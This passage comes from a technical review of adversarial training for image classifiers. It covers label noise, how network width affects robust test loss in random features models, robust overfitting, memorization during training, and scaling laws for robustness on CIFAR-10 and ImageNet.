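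Paleka and Sanyal tested whether a low effective dimension could explain such results. If it did, the noise rate needed to produce a given robust error should fall as the attack radius grows, following a power law with that dimension as its exponent. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, 10% wrong labels caused as much robust error at a radius of 0.004 as 70% did at 0.001. That would require a dimension below 2, far less than any plausible value for photographs. They conclude that the training method matters. A network seems to spread the effect of a wrong label over a much larger region than fitting the label requires, particularly in directions in which the data do not vary. They conjecture that a version of their bound with a realistic number of examples holds for networks with one hidden layer.

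Robustness also depends on which training labels are wrong. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with labels from human annotators, about 9% and 40% of which were wrong, respectively. These networks were more robust than ones trained on the same share of uniformly random errors. On CIFAR-10, the network that fitted the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. People tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few similar images around them, so few new inputs are close enough to be affected by the wrong label. Experiments with random label noise therefore probably overestimate how much robustness is lost by fitting the labels in ordinary data sets.

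### Fitting the labels and fitting the balls

These lower bounds apply to any function that fits the labels at the training points, but adversarial training minimizes the worst error in a ball of radius $r$ around each point. Suppose two training points lie within distance $r$ of each other and have labels 1 and $-1$. A function that fits both labels has a worst squared error of 4 in each ball, because each ball contains the other point. A function that outputs 0 throughout both balls has a worst squared error of 1. In regression, averaging conflicting labels can therefore reduce the adversarial training loss when the points are this close. Points with conflicting labels become this close at about the density where Peng and Yang's extra term becomes large. Peng and Yang therefore distinguish their result from Hassani and Javanmard's analysis of adversarially trained models, which do not interpolate.

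This pressure is weak when training points are far apart. Sanyal and colleagues randomized 15% of the MNIST training labels and compared ordinary with adversarial training. The ordinary network fitted every label, while the adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 had been randomized. Randomizing 15% of 60,000 labels makes roughly 8,000 of them wrong, so the adversarially trained network still fitted most of the wrong labels, although Sanyal and colleagues take the result as evidence that robust training avoids fitting noise.

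## How extra width changes the robust test loss of adversarially trained models

Whether adversarial training fits noisy labels depends partly on model width. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) derived the exact robust test loss of one simple kind of network as a function of width. They found that extra width generally raises the loss, sometimes above that of a model that always outputs zero.

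### Random features regression

A random features model is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^N a_j\,\varphi(w_j\cdot x),\qquad \varphi(t)=\max(0,t)-\frac1{\sqrt{2\pi}} .$$

The $w_j$ are random unit vectors, and training adjusts only the $N$ output weights $a_j$, so the width $N$ is also the number of trained parameters, called $p$ in earlier sections. Subtracting the constant makes each neuron's average output zero.

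The inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in each of $d$ coordinates, so their length is about $\sqrt d$. The labels are $y=\beta\cdot x+z$, where $\beta$ has length 1 and the noise $z$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The adversary can move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to $r$, which can change the correct output $\beta\cdot x$ by up to $r$. An attack with $r=1$ is strong because it can change $\beta\cdot x$ by its standard deviation, which is 1, even though $r$ is a tenth of the input's length when $d=100$.

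Training minimizes the robust training loss without any penalty on the weights. Hassani and Javanmard let $N$, $n$ and $d$ grow so that $N/d$ and $n/d$ approach fixed values. In this limit, random fluctuations average out, and the robust test loss depends only on the noise, the radius and these two ratios.

The first results were for linear regression. In *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) derived an exact formula for adversarially trained linear models in the same kind of limit. They plotted the clean test loss against $p/n$ and found double descent, with a peak that moves to larger $p/n$ as the radius grows. With more parameters than examples, adversarial training at small to moderate radii lowered the clean loss. With ten examples per parameter, it started to raise the clean loss at much smaller radii.

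But a linear model has one weight per input coordinate, so these curves don't show the effect of model size alone. Going from 100 to 200 weights also adds 100 unknown coefficients to the target and 100 directions in which the adversary can perturb the input. Even without an adversary, the best linear model in this setting has fewer parameters than examples. In random features regression, the number of features $N$ can grow while the data and the adversary stay the same.

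### From the worst perturbation to a formula

Hassani and Javanmard first simplify the adversary's problem. A ReLU neuron has slope 1 where $w_j\cdot x$ is positive and slope 0 where it is negative. A perturbation of fixed length barely changes most of the $N$ products $w_j\cdot x$, so nearly all neurons stay on the same side of zero. The network is then almost linear within the ball, and the adversary's best move is along the gradient. In the limit, the worst absolute error is

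$$|y-f(x)|+r\,\Big\lVert\sum_{j:\,w_j\cdot x>0}a_jw_j\Big\rVert .$$

The sum over active neurons is the gradient, and its length $s$ is nearly the same at almost every input. Each neuron is active at half of all inputs, and two nearly perpendicular neurons are both active at about a quarter of them. Averaging the squared length gives

$$s^2=\lVert b\rVert^2+\tfrac14\lVert a\rVert^2,\qquad b=\tfrac12\sum_j a_jw_j ,$$

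apart from a term that vanishes in the limit. Here $b\cdot x$ is the linear part of the network, and the second term comes from the kinks in the neurons.

The next step replaces the network with a linear model. For Gaussian inputs, $\varphi(t)$ is the sum of $t/2$ and a remainder that is uncorrelated with $t$ and has variance $\frac14-\frac1{2\pi}\approx0.091$. Hassani and Javanmard prove that substituting independent Gaussian noise for these remainders leaves the limiting losses unchanged, a property known as Gaussian equivalence. The clean test loss becomes

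$$M^2=\sigma^2+\lVert b-\beta\rVert^2+0.091\,\lVert a\rVert^2 .$$

A Gaussian error with standard deviation $M$ has an average absolute value of $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,M$, so

$$\text{robust test loss}=M^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,rMs+r^2s^2 .$$

It remains to find the weights that training produces. They depend on a random matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $N$ columns, one row of features per example. If the residuals are treated as separate variables, with a vector $u$ enforcing that they equal $y-Xa$, the training problem takes the form

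$$\min_a\max_u\ \ u\cdot Xa+\psi(a,u),$$

where $\psi$ is convex in $a$ and concave in $u$. For a Gaussian matrix $X$, the convex Gaussian min-max theorem allows $\lVert a\rVert\,g\cdot u+\lVert u\rVert\,h\cdot a$ to replace $u\cdot Xa$, where $g$ and $h$ are random vectors. The simpler problem has essentially the same limit and involves only $n+N$ random numbers instead of $nN$. In high dimension, these vectors affect the solution only through a few nearly constant quantities. What is left is a min-max problem over five ordinary numbers, which a computer can solve quickly.

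### How the loss changes with width

The table summarizes the curves of Hassani and Javanmard. A model that always outputs zero has a loss of $1+\sigma^2$ at every radius, and each curve approaches this value as $N/n$ goes to 0.

| Radius $r$ | Noise $\sigma^2$ | $n/d$ | Robust test loss as $N/n$ grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.5 | 3 | Double descent, with a peak at $N=n$ and the lowest loss at infinite width |
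| Up to 0.5 | 0 | 3 | Lowest at a finite width above $N=n$, then rises |
| Up to 0.05 | 0.5 | 3 | Lowest at a finite width above $N=n$, then rises |
| 1 or more | All levels plotted | 3 | Rises to a peak above $N=n$, then falls, but stays above $1+\sigma^2$ |
| 0.1 | One of the levels plotted | 100 or 1,000 | Rises over the whole range plotted |

In finite-size experiments with $d=100$, $n=300$ and $\sigma^2=0.5$, the average losses from adversarial training by gradient descent closely matched the formula's predicted curves.

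The row for radius 1 or more is less alarming than it looks, because even the best linear function improves little or not at all on the zero model at such radii. By the loss formula of Javanmard and colleagues, the linear function with the lowest robust loss is always a shrunken copy of the true one. Without noise, the best choice at $r=1$ is $0.5\,\beta\cdot x$, with a loss of 0.90 compared with 1 for the zero model. With $\sigma^2=0.5$, the possible improvement at $r=1$ is less than 0.001. From about $r=1.25$, no linear function has a lower robust loss than the zero model, even without noise. Adversarial training still does worse than it should at these radii.

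The curves at small radii are stronger evidence against extra width because the true function has a low robust loss there, only 0.01 at $r=0.1$ without noise. The rise in robust test loss with width at $n/d=100$ makes sense because a network with $N=n/10$ already has ten neurons per input dimension, more than enough to represent a linear target. In another noise setting at $r=0.1$, the best width is below $N=n$ whenever $n/d$ is at least 10.

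### Why a very wide model predicts almost nothing

The formulas also give the loss at extreme widths. Suppose $N$ is much larger than $n$ and $d$. One can then choose output weights with $b=0$ that fit every training label using only the nonlinear remainders of the neurons. The remainders form nearly perpendicular vectors for different examples, so this requires weights with a squared length of only about $\frac{1+\sigma^2}{0.091}\cdot\frac nN$. The slope of this exact fit satisfies

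$$s^2\approx2.75\,(1+\sigma^2)\,\frac nN .$$

This exact fit has robust training loss $r^2s^2$, which goes to zero as the width grows. Adversarial training must reach a loss at least this low, and every model's robust training loss is at least $r^2$ times its squared slope. The trained model's slope is therefore at most $s$, and so is the length of its linear part $b$.

With $N=100n$ and no noise, the trained model's slope is at most about 0.17, while the target's slope is 1. The model's clean test loss is therefore at least $0.83^2\approx0.69$, even though its robust training loss at $r=0.1$ is below 0.0003. As $N/n$ goes to infinity, the robust test loss approaches $1+\sigma^2$ for every fixed radius $r>0$. The model then behaves like the bump function, with the right output around each training point and an output close to zero elsewhere.

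A narrow network can fit the labels well only by learning the target. Extra width at first helps the network represent the target, but further width makes it easy to fit the labels without learning the target.

This argument does not apply at $r=0$, where a steep slope is not penalized. Ordinary training from zero weights finds the exact fit with the smallest $\lVert a\rVert$. In a very wide network, the linear part needs much smaller weights than the remainders do, so this fit relies heavily on the linear part. With $n/d=3$, it captures about 86% of the target on average. The curve for radii near 0, which has its minimum at infinite width, therefore describes ordinary training. Under adversarial training at any fixed positive radius, however small, the loss must approach $1+\sigma^2$ as width grows.

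The calculation also suggests why the peak shifts beyond $N=n$. Under adversarial training, having enough parameters to fit every label is not sufficient, because the fit also has to be worth the slope it requires. The exact fit with $b=0$ has a lower robust training loss than the zero model only if

$$\frac Nn>1+\frac dn+2.75\,r^2 .$$

With $n/d=3$, this threshold is about 4 at $r=1$ and 12 at $r=2$. It is only a rough guide to the peak, because other fits can have a lower loss, but it moves in the same direction as the peaks in the plots.

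Penalizing slope does not cause this damage when the model cannot memorize its data. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) studies linear models that receive a new example at every training step. With squared loss and a single Gaussian class, adversarial training acts like ordinary least squares with a ridge penalty whose strength adapts during training. If training converges, it reaches the solution of a ridge regression problem. At $r=0.1$ and $\sigma^2=0.5$, the linear function with the lowest robust test loss keeps about 94% of the true weights, while the random features model with $N=100n$ keeps at most about 20% because it can reduce its slope further by memorizing the labels.

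### Why this does not contradict the law of robustness

The law of robustness limits how smooth a model can be if it fits the training labels. Hassani and Javanmard's curves show a different quantity, the worst-case loss on new inputs, which can rise even as the model gets wider and smoother.

Very wide random features models do exactly this. The law assumes inputs of length about 1, so we have to divide the inputs by $\sqrt d$, which multiplies all slopes by $\sqrt d$. The bound on the slope of the trained model becomes

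$$\sqrt d\,s\ \lesssim\ 1.7\,\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{N}} .$$

With $p=N$, this is the same rate as in the law. Here $s$ is the slope at typical inputs, and the Lipschitz constant may be larger. Extra parameters therefore make the fit smoother where most inputs lie, at the best rate one could hope for. The robust test loss is high because the model no longer predicts the labels of new inputs.

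The law also applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level, and a model can be robust without fitting the data that closely. Hassani and Javanmard point out that an underparameterized model may fit the training data imperfectly and still have a small Lipschitz constant. With 100 examples per dimension, for instance, a network with a few neurons per dimension can approximate $\beta\cdot x$ but has too few parameters to fit the noise.

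The scale of the perturbations matters too. On inputs of length 1, the radius in these experiments is $r/\sqrt d$. A function with the smallest slope the law allows, $\sqrt{nd/N}$, can change its output by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{N}}\cdot\frac r{\sqrt d}=r\sqrt{\frac nN}$$

within that radius. To keep this change small, an exact fit needs $N/n$ to be large compared with $r^2$, but it does not need $nd$ parameters. A Lipschitz constant of order 1 would take about $nd$ parameters, or $N/n$ of order $d$. Since $d$ goes to infinity in the limit Hassani and Javanmard study, that point lies beyond the end of every curve.

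Finally, the two results hold different things fixed. The law describes how smooth any function with $p$ parameters can be at a given quality of fit. Hassani and Javanmard fix the data distribution, the sample size and the training objective, and vary only the width. Their curves depend on $N/n$, but removing examples is not equivalent to widening the network, because it also changes $n/d$. Min, Chen and Karbasi prove in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* that adding examples can raise the clean test loss of an adversarially trained linear classifier. With a moderately strong adversary, the loss falls, rises and then falls again as examples are added. With a sufficiently strong one, it keeps rising once the sample is large enough.

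### Does the harm survive a penalty on the weights?

Hassani and Javanmard's model has no penalty on the size of its weights. A well-chosen penalty would at least keep the loss from exceeding $1+\sigma^2$, since a strong enough one shrinks the model to zero, where the loss is $1+\sigma^2$. It could also discourage memorization. With a ridge penalty and no adversarial training, a very wide random features model acts like ridge regression on the original inputs, so it still learns the linear target.

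*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) derives exact formulas for adversarial training with a ridge penalty. In its model, $d$ hidden variables determine the label, a linear classifier sees $p$ noisy features of them, and the adversary perturbs the hidden variables. This setup is closely related to random features with width $p$. When both the penalty and the training radius were tuned for each $p/n$, the robust test error stayed roughly constant over the plotted range, rising at most slightly as $p/n$ grew. Good tuning thus removes most of the harm from extra width, but extra width still does not lower this error.

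They also measured error under attacks that leave the true score unchanged, which they call consistent. Donhauser and colleagues restricted their adversary in the same way. The overall error under consistent attacks fell as $p/n$ grew, but the share of inputs that the classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it stayed flat or rose slightly. Extra features therefore reduced the overall error without making correct predictions harder to change.

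These trends reverse at extreme widths, where the overall error under consistent attacks rises and the share of overturned predictions falls. Vilucchio and colleagues show that the correlation between the classifier's output and the true score shrinks like $\sqrt{d/p}$ at these widths. Accuracy approaches chance even on unaltered inputs, so attacks have fewer correct predictions to overturn.

In the main version of this model, every feature after the first $d$ is pure noise, so adding more gives the classifier no new information. The same behavior was also reported when the features are random mixtures of the hidden variables. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images labeled by a linear rule, with the penalty and training radius fixed, the share of overturned predictions rose with $p$, while the overall error under consistent attacks rose or fell depending on $n/d$.

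### Other targets and trained features

A linear target is a poor test of a wide network's strengths. Once a network can represent $\beta\cdot x$, the nonlinear parts of its neurons carry no further information about the label, but they can still fit noise. A curved target would probably not help much in this limit, because Gaussian equivalence treats the nonlinear part of each neuron as noise, so a random features model with $n$ proportional to $d$ has little ability to learn curvature. Learning a curved target takes either more data per dimension or neurons that adapt to the target.

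The fixed first layer is a more serious limitation. In an ordinary network, training can turn the neurons toward the directions that matter, whereas random features stay spread over all directions. Vilucchio and colleagues found the same trends when they trained a two-layer ReLU network on their data, so the trends are not specific to linear classifiers. However, the experiment does not test the effect of a wider hidden layer, because they kept that layer at 256 neurons and varied only the number of input features, from 1,000 to 16,000.

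*Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (2024) studies targets that depend on only a few directions in the input, of which $\beta\cdot x$ is the simplest example. Its algorithm first learns these directions and then robustly trains the output layer. Because the output layer then works with only a few directions, the number of neurons and additional examples needed for robust learning does not depend on the input dimension $d$.

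*On achieving optimal adversarial test error* proves that idealized adversarial training can reach the lowest possible robust test error while the weights stay close to their starting values. The neurons hardly change in that regime, so fixed features do not always prevent robust generalization. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2024) proves that, under an assumption on the data distribution, adversarially trained networks can fit noisy training data and still generalize well under attack. These results show that neither width nor interpolation always harms adversarial training, but they do not show how the robust test loss of a fully trained network changes as it gets wider.

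## What adversarial training finds, and what larger networks change

Counting parameters shows which classifiers a network can represent, and the random features formulas describe training only when the first layer is fixed. When every layer is trained, most of the evidence comes from experiments. Longer adversarial training and extra width both let a network fit its training data more closely, but longer training eventually makes the network less robust on new inputs, while wider networks are usually more robust.

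### Robust overfitting

With ordinary training, an image network usually gets no worse on new images even if training continues long after it has fitted every label. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, gave the first systematic account of how adversarial training differs. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, which lowers the learning rate (the scale of each parameter update) after 100 passes through the training images and again after 150. The robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first drop in learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the robust training error kept falling.

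The same thing happened on other data sets and under both common norms. The table compares the lowest robust test error during training with the average over the last five passes. The $\ell_\infty$ radius is 8/255, except on ImageNet, where it is 4/255.

| Data set | $\ell_\infty$, lowest | $\ell_\infty$, final | $\ell_2$, lowest | $\ell_2$, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% | 25.2% | 26.4% |
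| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 63.0% | 94.8% |

For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training robust models that other researchers had published. They also tried lowering the learning rate more gradually on CIFAR-10. The curves became smoother, but the networks still overfitted, and their best checkpoints were worse than those from a sudden drop.

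The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping the checkpoint that does best on images held out from training. Early stopping accounted for much of the field's apparent progress. TRADES, a method that penalizes changes in the prediction within the ball around each input, had reported a robust test error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues found that this figure depended on an early checkpoint. When they trained TRADES to the end, the error rose to 50.6%. Ordinary adversarial training with early stopping reached 42.3% with the same architecture and attack. Choosing the checkpoint by its test error biases the reported error downward, but only slightly here. A smaller network had a robust test error of 46.9% when its checkpoint was chosen on 1,000 held-out training images, and 46.7% when it was chosen on the test set.

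Other standard remedies for overfitting did no better. On that smaller network, penalizing the weights, masking parts of images and blending pairs of images all left a final error between 48.8% and 55.2%. Only additional data clearly helped. With 500,000 extra images, labeled by an ordinary classifier, the best checkpoint had an error of 40.2%. But the error fluctuated so much between passes that early stopping was still necessary.

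Later work has looked for the cause in particular training examples and in the loss of smoothness. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, rank examples by their average loss during training and find that the hard ones make robust overfitting worse and that giving them less weight reduces it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, try to make the trained network smoother, in part by having it learn from the outputs of other trained networks. The problem persists at larger scale. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reports oscillating losses and overfitting on ImageNet even with generated training images, and proposes ways to reduce both.

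Bubeck and Sellke suggest that stopping training at the noise level could avoid the need for very large models, and they cite experiments by Rice and colleagues as confirmation. The experiments show that stopping early helps, but Rice and colleagues didn't measure the noise level. Early stopping also didn't remove the benefit of size, since the best checkpoints of wider networks were more robust than those of narrower ones.

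### How training can end in memorization

Li and Li prove that adversarial training can produce a network that behaves like their patched classifier, in a setting simple enough to follow step by step. Each input has a correct label $y=\pm1$ and consists of several patches of $d$ numbers. One patch holds the signal $y\alpha w^*$, where $w^*$ is a fixed vector of length 1 and $\alpha$ is the signal's strength. The other patches hold Gaussian noise perpendicular to $w^*$, with variance $\sigma_p^2$ per coordinate. Li and Li compare the signal to a dog's nose in a photograph and the noise to the background.

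The network applies the same $m$ neurons to every patch and adds up the results. With a cubic activation, its output is $f(X)=\frac12\sum_r\sum_j(w_r\cdot X[j])^3$, where $X[j]$ is the $j$-th patch. The prediction is correct when $y f(X)$ is positive, and

$$y f(X)=\tfrac12\big(\alpha^3U+V(X)\big),\qquad U=\sum_r(w_r\cdot w^*)^3,\qquad V(X)=\sum_r\sum_{\text{noise }j}(w_r\cdot yX[j])^3 .$$

$U$ measures how well the network has learned the signal, which is the same for every input, and $V$ measures how well it recognizes the noise in one particular input.

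The adversary may change only the signal patch, and only along $w^*$. Its radius $r$ is slightly less than $\alpha$, so it can shrink the signal to almost nothing but not reverse it. Under the strongest attack, $\alpha^3U$ becomes $(\alpha-r)^3U$. Training minimizes

$$\text{clean loss}+\lambda\,(\text{worst loss in the ball}-\text{clean loss}),$$

averaged over the training examples, by gradient descent. At $\lambda=1$ this is the ordinary objective of adversarial training. Li and Li assume $\lambda<1$, which leaves some weight on the unaltered inputs.

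Training then goes through three phases.

1. **The network learns part of the signal.** Every example contains the same signal, so their gradients add up. The weights along $w^*$ grow at a rate proportional to their own square, slowly at first and then very quickly, until $\alpha^3U$ is of order 1.
2. **The signal stops growing.** The network now classifies the unaltered inputs correctly, so they contribute little to the gradient. The attacked inputs still have a high loss, but their gradient along $w^*$ contains the factor $(\alpha-r)^3$, which is close to zero.
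3. **The network memorizes the noise.** The remaining way to reduce the loss on an attacked training input is to recognize its noise patches. The weights in those directions grow in the same accelerating way until $V$ is of order 1 for every training example.

Memorization comes last because each noise patch belongs to only one of the $n$ examples. For the cubic activation, the times that Li and Li give for the two kinds of growth have a ratio of order

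$$\frac{\text{time to memorize the noise}}{\text{time to learn the signal}}\ \approx\ n\left(\frac{\alpha}{\sigma_p\sqrt d}\right)^3 ,$$

where $\sigma_p\sqrt d$ is the typical length of a noise patch. More examples or a stronger signal delay memorization relative to learning. The table shows what the trained network relies on.

| Input | Signal term | Noise term | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, unaltered | Order 1 | Order 1 | Correct |
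| Training, attacked | Near 0 | Order 1 | Correct |
| New, unaltered | Order 1 | Near 0 | Correct |
| New, attacked | Near 0 | Near 0, with a random sign | Correct about half the time |

As $d$ grows, the clean test error and the robust training error both go to zero, but the robust test error is at least one half in the limit. A linear function that sums $w^*\cdot X[j]$ over the patches is correct on every attacked input, so a lack of parameters cannot explain the robust test error. Training doesn't find an equivalent function because the attacked signal is too weak to learn from, while the noise in the training examples is easy to memorize.

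The result depends on the size of the attack. Inputs from opposite classes can be as close as $2\alpha$, so the robustness ratio is $r/\alpha$, which the theorem sets just below 1. On CIFAR-10, the usual ratio is about 0.29. At that ratio, an attacked signal in this model would keep 71% of its strength and $0.71^3$, or about 36%, of its effect on the output, and the second phase would no longer follow. The first phase also relies on the weight that $\lambda<1$ leaves on unaltered inputs. At $\lambda=1$, the entire gradient along $w^*$ would contain the tiny factor $(\alpha-r)^3$, so the theorem does not cover the form of adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues use.

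Li and Li also simulated the model with 10 neurons, $\lambda=0.9$ and 20 training examples, each made of two patches of 100 numbers. After 100 steps, the network classified all the training inputs correctly, with or without an attack. On new inputs, it was 98.5% accurate without an attack and 17.5% under attack. The signal and the noise rose in the predicted order.

In this run, however, both $\alpha$ and $r$ were 10, so the adversary could erase the signal completely. A positive and a negative input with the same noise then become identical, and no classifier can have a robust test accuracy above 50%. The low accuracy on new inputs is therefore partly a result of how $\alpha$ and $r$ were set. The 100% accuracy on attacked training inputs is more informative, because a network can classify an input without its signal only by having memorized the noise.

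### What wider networks gain

Li and Li also trained networks of different widths on real images. For CIFAR-10 they used WideResNets, convolutional networks in which a width factor multiplies the number of channels in most layers. The number of parameters grows roughly with the square of this factor, so the widest network has about a hundred times as many as the narrowest. For MNIST they scaled up a very small convolutional network in a similar way. The $\ell_\infty$ perturbation radii were the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

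| Data set and width factor | Clean test accuracy | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Robust gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 82.56% | 64.19% | 43.39% | 20.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 84.92% | 79.82% | 43.74% | 36.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 | 85.83% | 97.37% | 46.25% | 51.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 86.05% | 99.57% | 50.08% | 49.5 |
| MNIST, 1 to 8 | 11.35% | 11.70% | 11.35% | 0.4 |
| MNIST, 12 | 95.06% | 99.30% | 77.96% | 21.3 |
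| MNIST, 16 | 94.85% | 99.50% | 83.43% | 16.1 |

On CIFAR-10, widening the network at first mainly improves its fit to the training balls. From width 1 to width 5, robust training accuracy rises by 33 points and robust test accuracy by only 3. The gap between them narrows slightly at width 10, where robust training accuracy can barely rise further but robust test accuracy gains another 4 points. On MNIST, the gap also narrows from the second-largest network to the largest.

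The size of the gap is a poor guide to robustness on new inputs. The narrowest CIFAR-10 network has the smallest gap and the lowest robust test accuracy, and the smallest MNIST networks have almost no gap because they predict the same label for every image. The table supports the more modest claim that a network can become much better at fitting the training balls while improving only a little elsewhere.

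Rice and colleagues also varied the width of WideResNets and compared the best checkpoint with the end of training. The final robust test error followed a double descent curve as width increased. At every width, the network was clearly less robust at the end of training than at its best checkpoint, but the best checkpoints kept improving with width. Double descent in width and robust overfitting during training are therefore separate effects that can occur in the same network.

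Wu, Chen and colleagues identified where the improvement comes from in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020). A network is robust at an input if its prediction is correct and no allowed perturbation changes it. They define perturbation stability as the share of inputs that meet the second condition, whether or not the prediction is correct. They trained WideResNets with TRADES on CIFAR-10, varying the network's width and the weight $\lambda$ on the robustness penalty. The first three rows of the table use the standard value of $\lambda$, and the last three use the best value for each width.

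| Width factor | $\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.78% | 71.92% | 48.01% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

In these experiments, wider networks are more accurate but less stable at a fixed $\lambda$, and increasing the width from 5 to 10 does not improve robust accuracy. With the best $\lambda$ for each width, all three networks have almost the same stability, about 72%, but the widest network's clean and robust accuracy are both 8.4 points higher than the narrowest's.

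Researchers had often tuned $\lambda$ on a narrow network and used the same value for a wide one, which made wide networks look worse than they were. Wu and colleagues propose adjusting $\lambda$ during training to keep the ratio of clean loss to robustness penalty at the value that worked best for a narrow network. For the widest network, this reached 56.46% robust accuracy in 50 hours of computation, including the time to tune the narrow network. Trying six values of $\lambda$ took 192 hours and reached 56.43%.

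They explain the loss of stability by steepness. For wide networks whose weights stay close to their starting values, they prove that the slope of the loss near an input is at most of order $\sqrt{mH}$, where $m$ is the width and $H$ the number of layers. An upper bound that grows with width does not show that the slope itself grows, so the theorem alone does not establish the explanation. Their measurements are better evidence, since the steepest slopes they found near training inputs did increase with width. (They measured the slope of the loss, not of the network's output.)

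The law of robustness allows this because it sets only a minimum steepness. The mechanism is nearly the opposite of the one in the random features model, where extra width flattened the function until it predicted almost nothing on new inputs.

Stability also helps explain robust overfitting. An untrained network that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable, and stability falls as the network learns to tell the classes apart. Wu and colleagues found that the late rise in robust test error came mainly from a further loss of stability, not from worse predictions on unaltered images. Li and Li's trained network fails in the same way. Its clean test error is low, but an attack can easily change its predictions.

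### The jump on MNIST and the forecast for ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke estimated 1 to 10 million parameters for MNIST, while robust test accuracy in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues jumped at around 200,000. Bubeck and Sellke note that the classical rule of one parameter per equation would suggest only about 10,000. Their law therefore comes closer to the sizes at which robust accuracy is high, 200,000 to 3 million parameters or more.

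In Li and Li's MNIST experiments, robust test accuracy stays at 11% up to width factor 8 and reaches 78% at width factor 12. If the convolutions preserve the image size, the jump falls between roughly 210,000 and 460,000 parameters. Robust *training* accuracy jumps at the same point, from 11.7% to 99.3%. Below it, adversarial training produces a network that always predicts the same digit, even though ordinary training of the same network gives an accurate classifier. The jump therefore marks the size at which adversarial training begins to fit the training balls at all. This makes the comparison with a law about training data more reasonable, but it also makes the jump weak evidence of how many parameters are needed to close the gap on new inputs.

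The comparison has other weaknesses, most of which Bubeck and Sellke point out. Their law concerns Euclidean distance, but the experiments use $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. On MNIST, an $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.3 in each of 784 pixels has a Euclidean length of 8.4, while a typical digit image has a length of about 9. No classifier could be robust to every Euclidean change of that size. The law also depends on the noise level, which is unknown for MNIST. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively take it to be the clean test error of reasonably good models, a couple of percent, and so count a training error of that size as a fit below the noise level.

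Bubeck and Sellke's forecast for ImageNet is even more sensitive to its assumptions. ImageNet has about 14 million images of roughly 200,000 numbers each, and they guess that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude lower, which gives 10 to 100 billion parameters. Pope and colleagues estimated an intrinsic dimension of 26 to 43, which would reduce the forecast to 0.4 to 0.6 billion. Networks of that size already existed when Bubeck and Sellke wrote. Bubeck and Sellke mention that data on a small surface behave as if they had more dimensions, which is a reason to prefer a higher figure. For example, a sphere of radius 1/2 counts as having four times its actual dimension.

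Robustness on ImageNet has since improved a great deal without models of 10 billion parameters. The best checkpoint in the $\ell_\infty$ experiments of Rice and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 37.3%. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reports 71.54% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Researchers have now adversarially trained vision models with about a billion parameters, a tenth of the lower end of the forecast.

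Size explains only part of the improvement. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that minor changes to the architecture and training procedure significantly affected robustness. One of the most notable changes was using a few convolutions in place of the layer that cuts the image into patches. The forecast could still be right about what near-perfect robustness would take, since even the best of these models fails on more than a quarter of attacked images. But the forecast does not describe a size below which adversarial training achieves little.

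### Separating size, data and compute

The most thorough attempt to separate the effects of size, data and compute is by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They adversarially trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven versions of image generators, ranging from poor to very good. With $p$ parameters and $n$ training images, they fitted the loss on attacked test images with the formula

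$$\text{loss}\ \approx\ \frac{A}{p^{a}}+\frac{B}{n^{b}}+E .$$

The first term falls as the network grows and the second as the data grow, while $E$ remains no matter how large both become. Both $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the generated images. $E$ is 0.56 for one of the better existing generators and would be 0.48 for images that matched the real distribution perfectly. With that existing generator and $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, about ten thousand times the compute of the paper's largest training run, the formula predicts a loss of 0.61, which further scaling could reduce by only 0.05.

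Training takes about $7{,}822\,pn$ operations, compared with $6\,pn$ for an ordinary language model. The ten attack steps per image multiply the training compute by about nine. Most of the remaining difference comes from convolution, which applies each weight at many positions in the image. With good images, the best allocation under the formula increases network size and data at nearly the same rate as each other when the compute budget grows, with $p$ proportional to the budget to the power 0.48 and $n$ to the power 0.52. With the worst images, more data helps less, and a simpler fit gives exponents of 0.73 for size and 0.27 for data.

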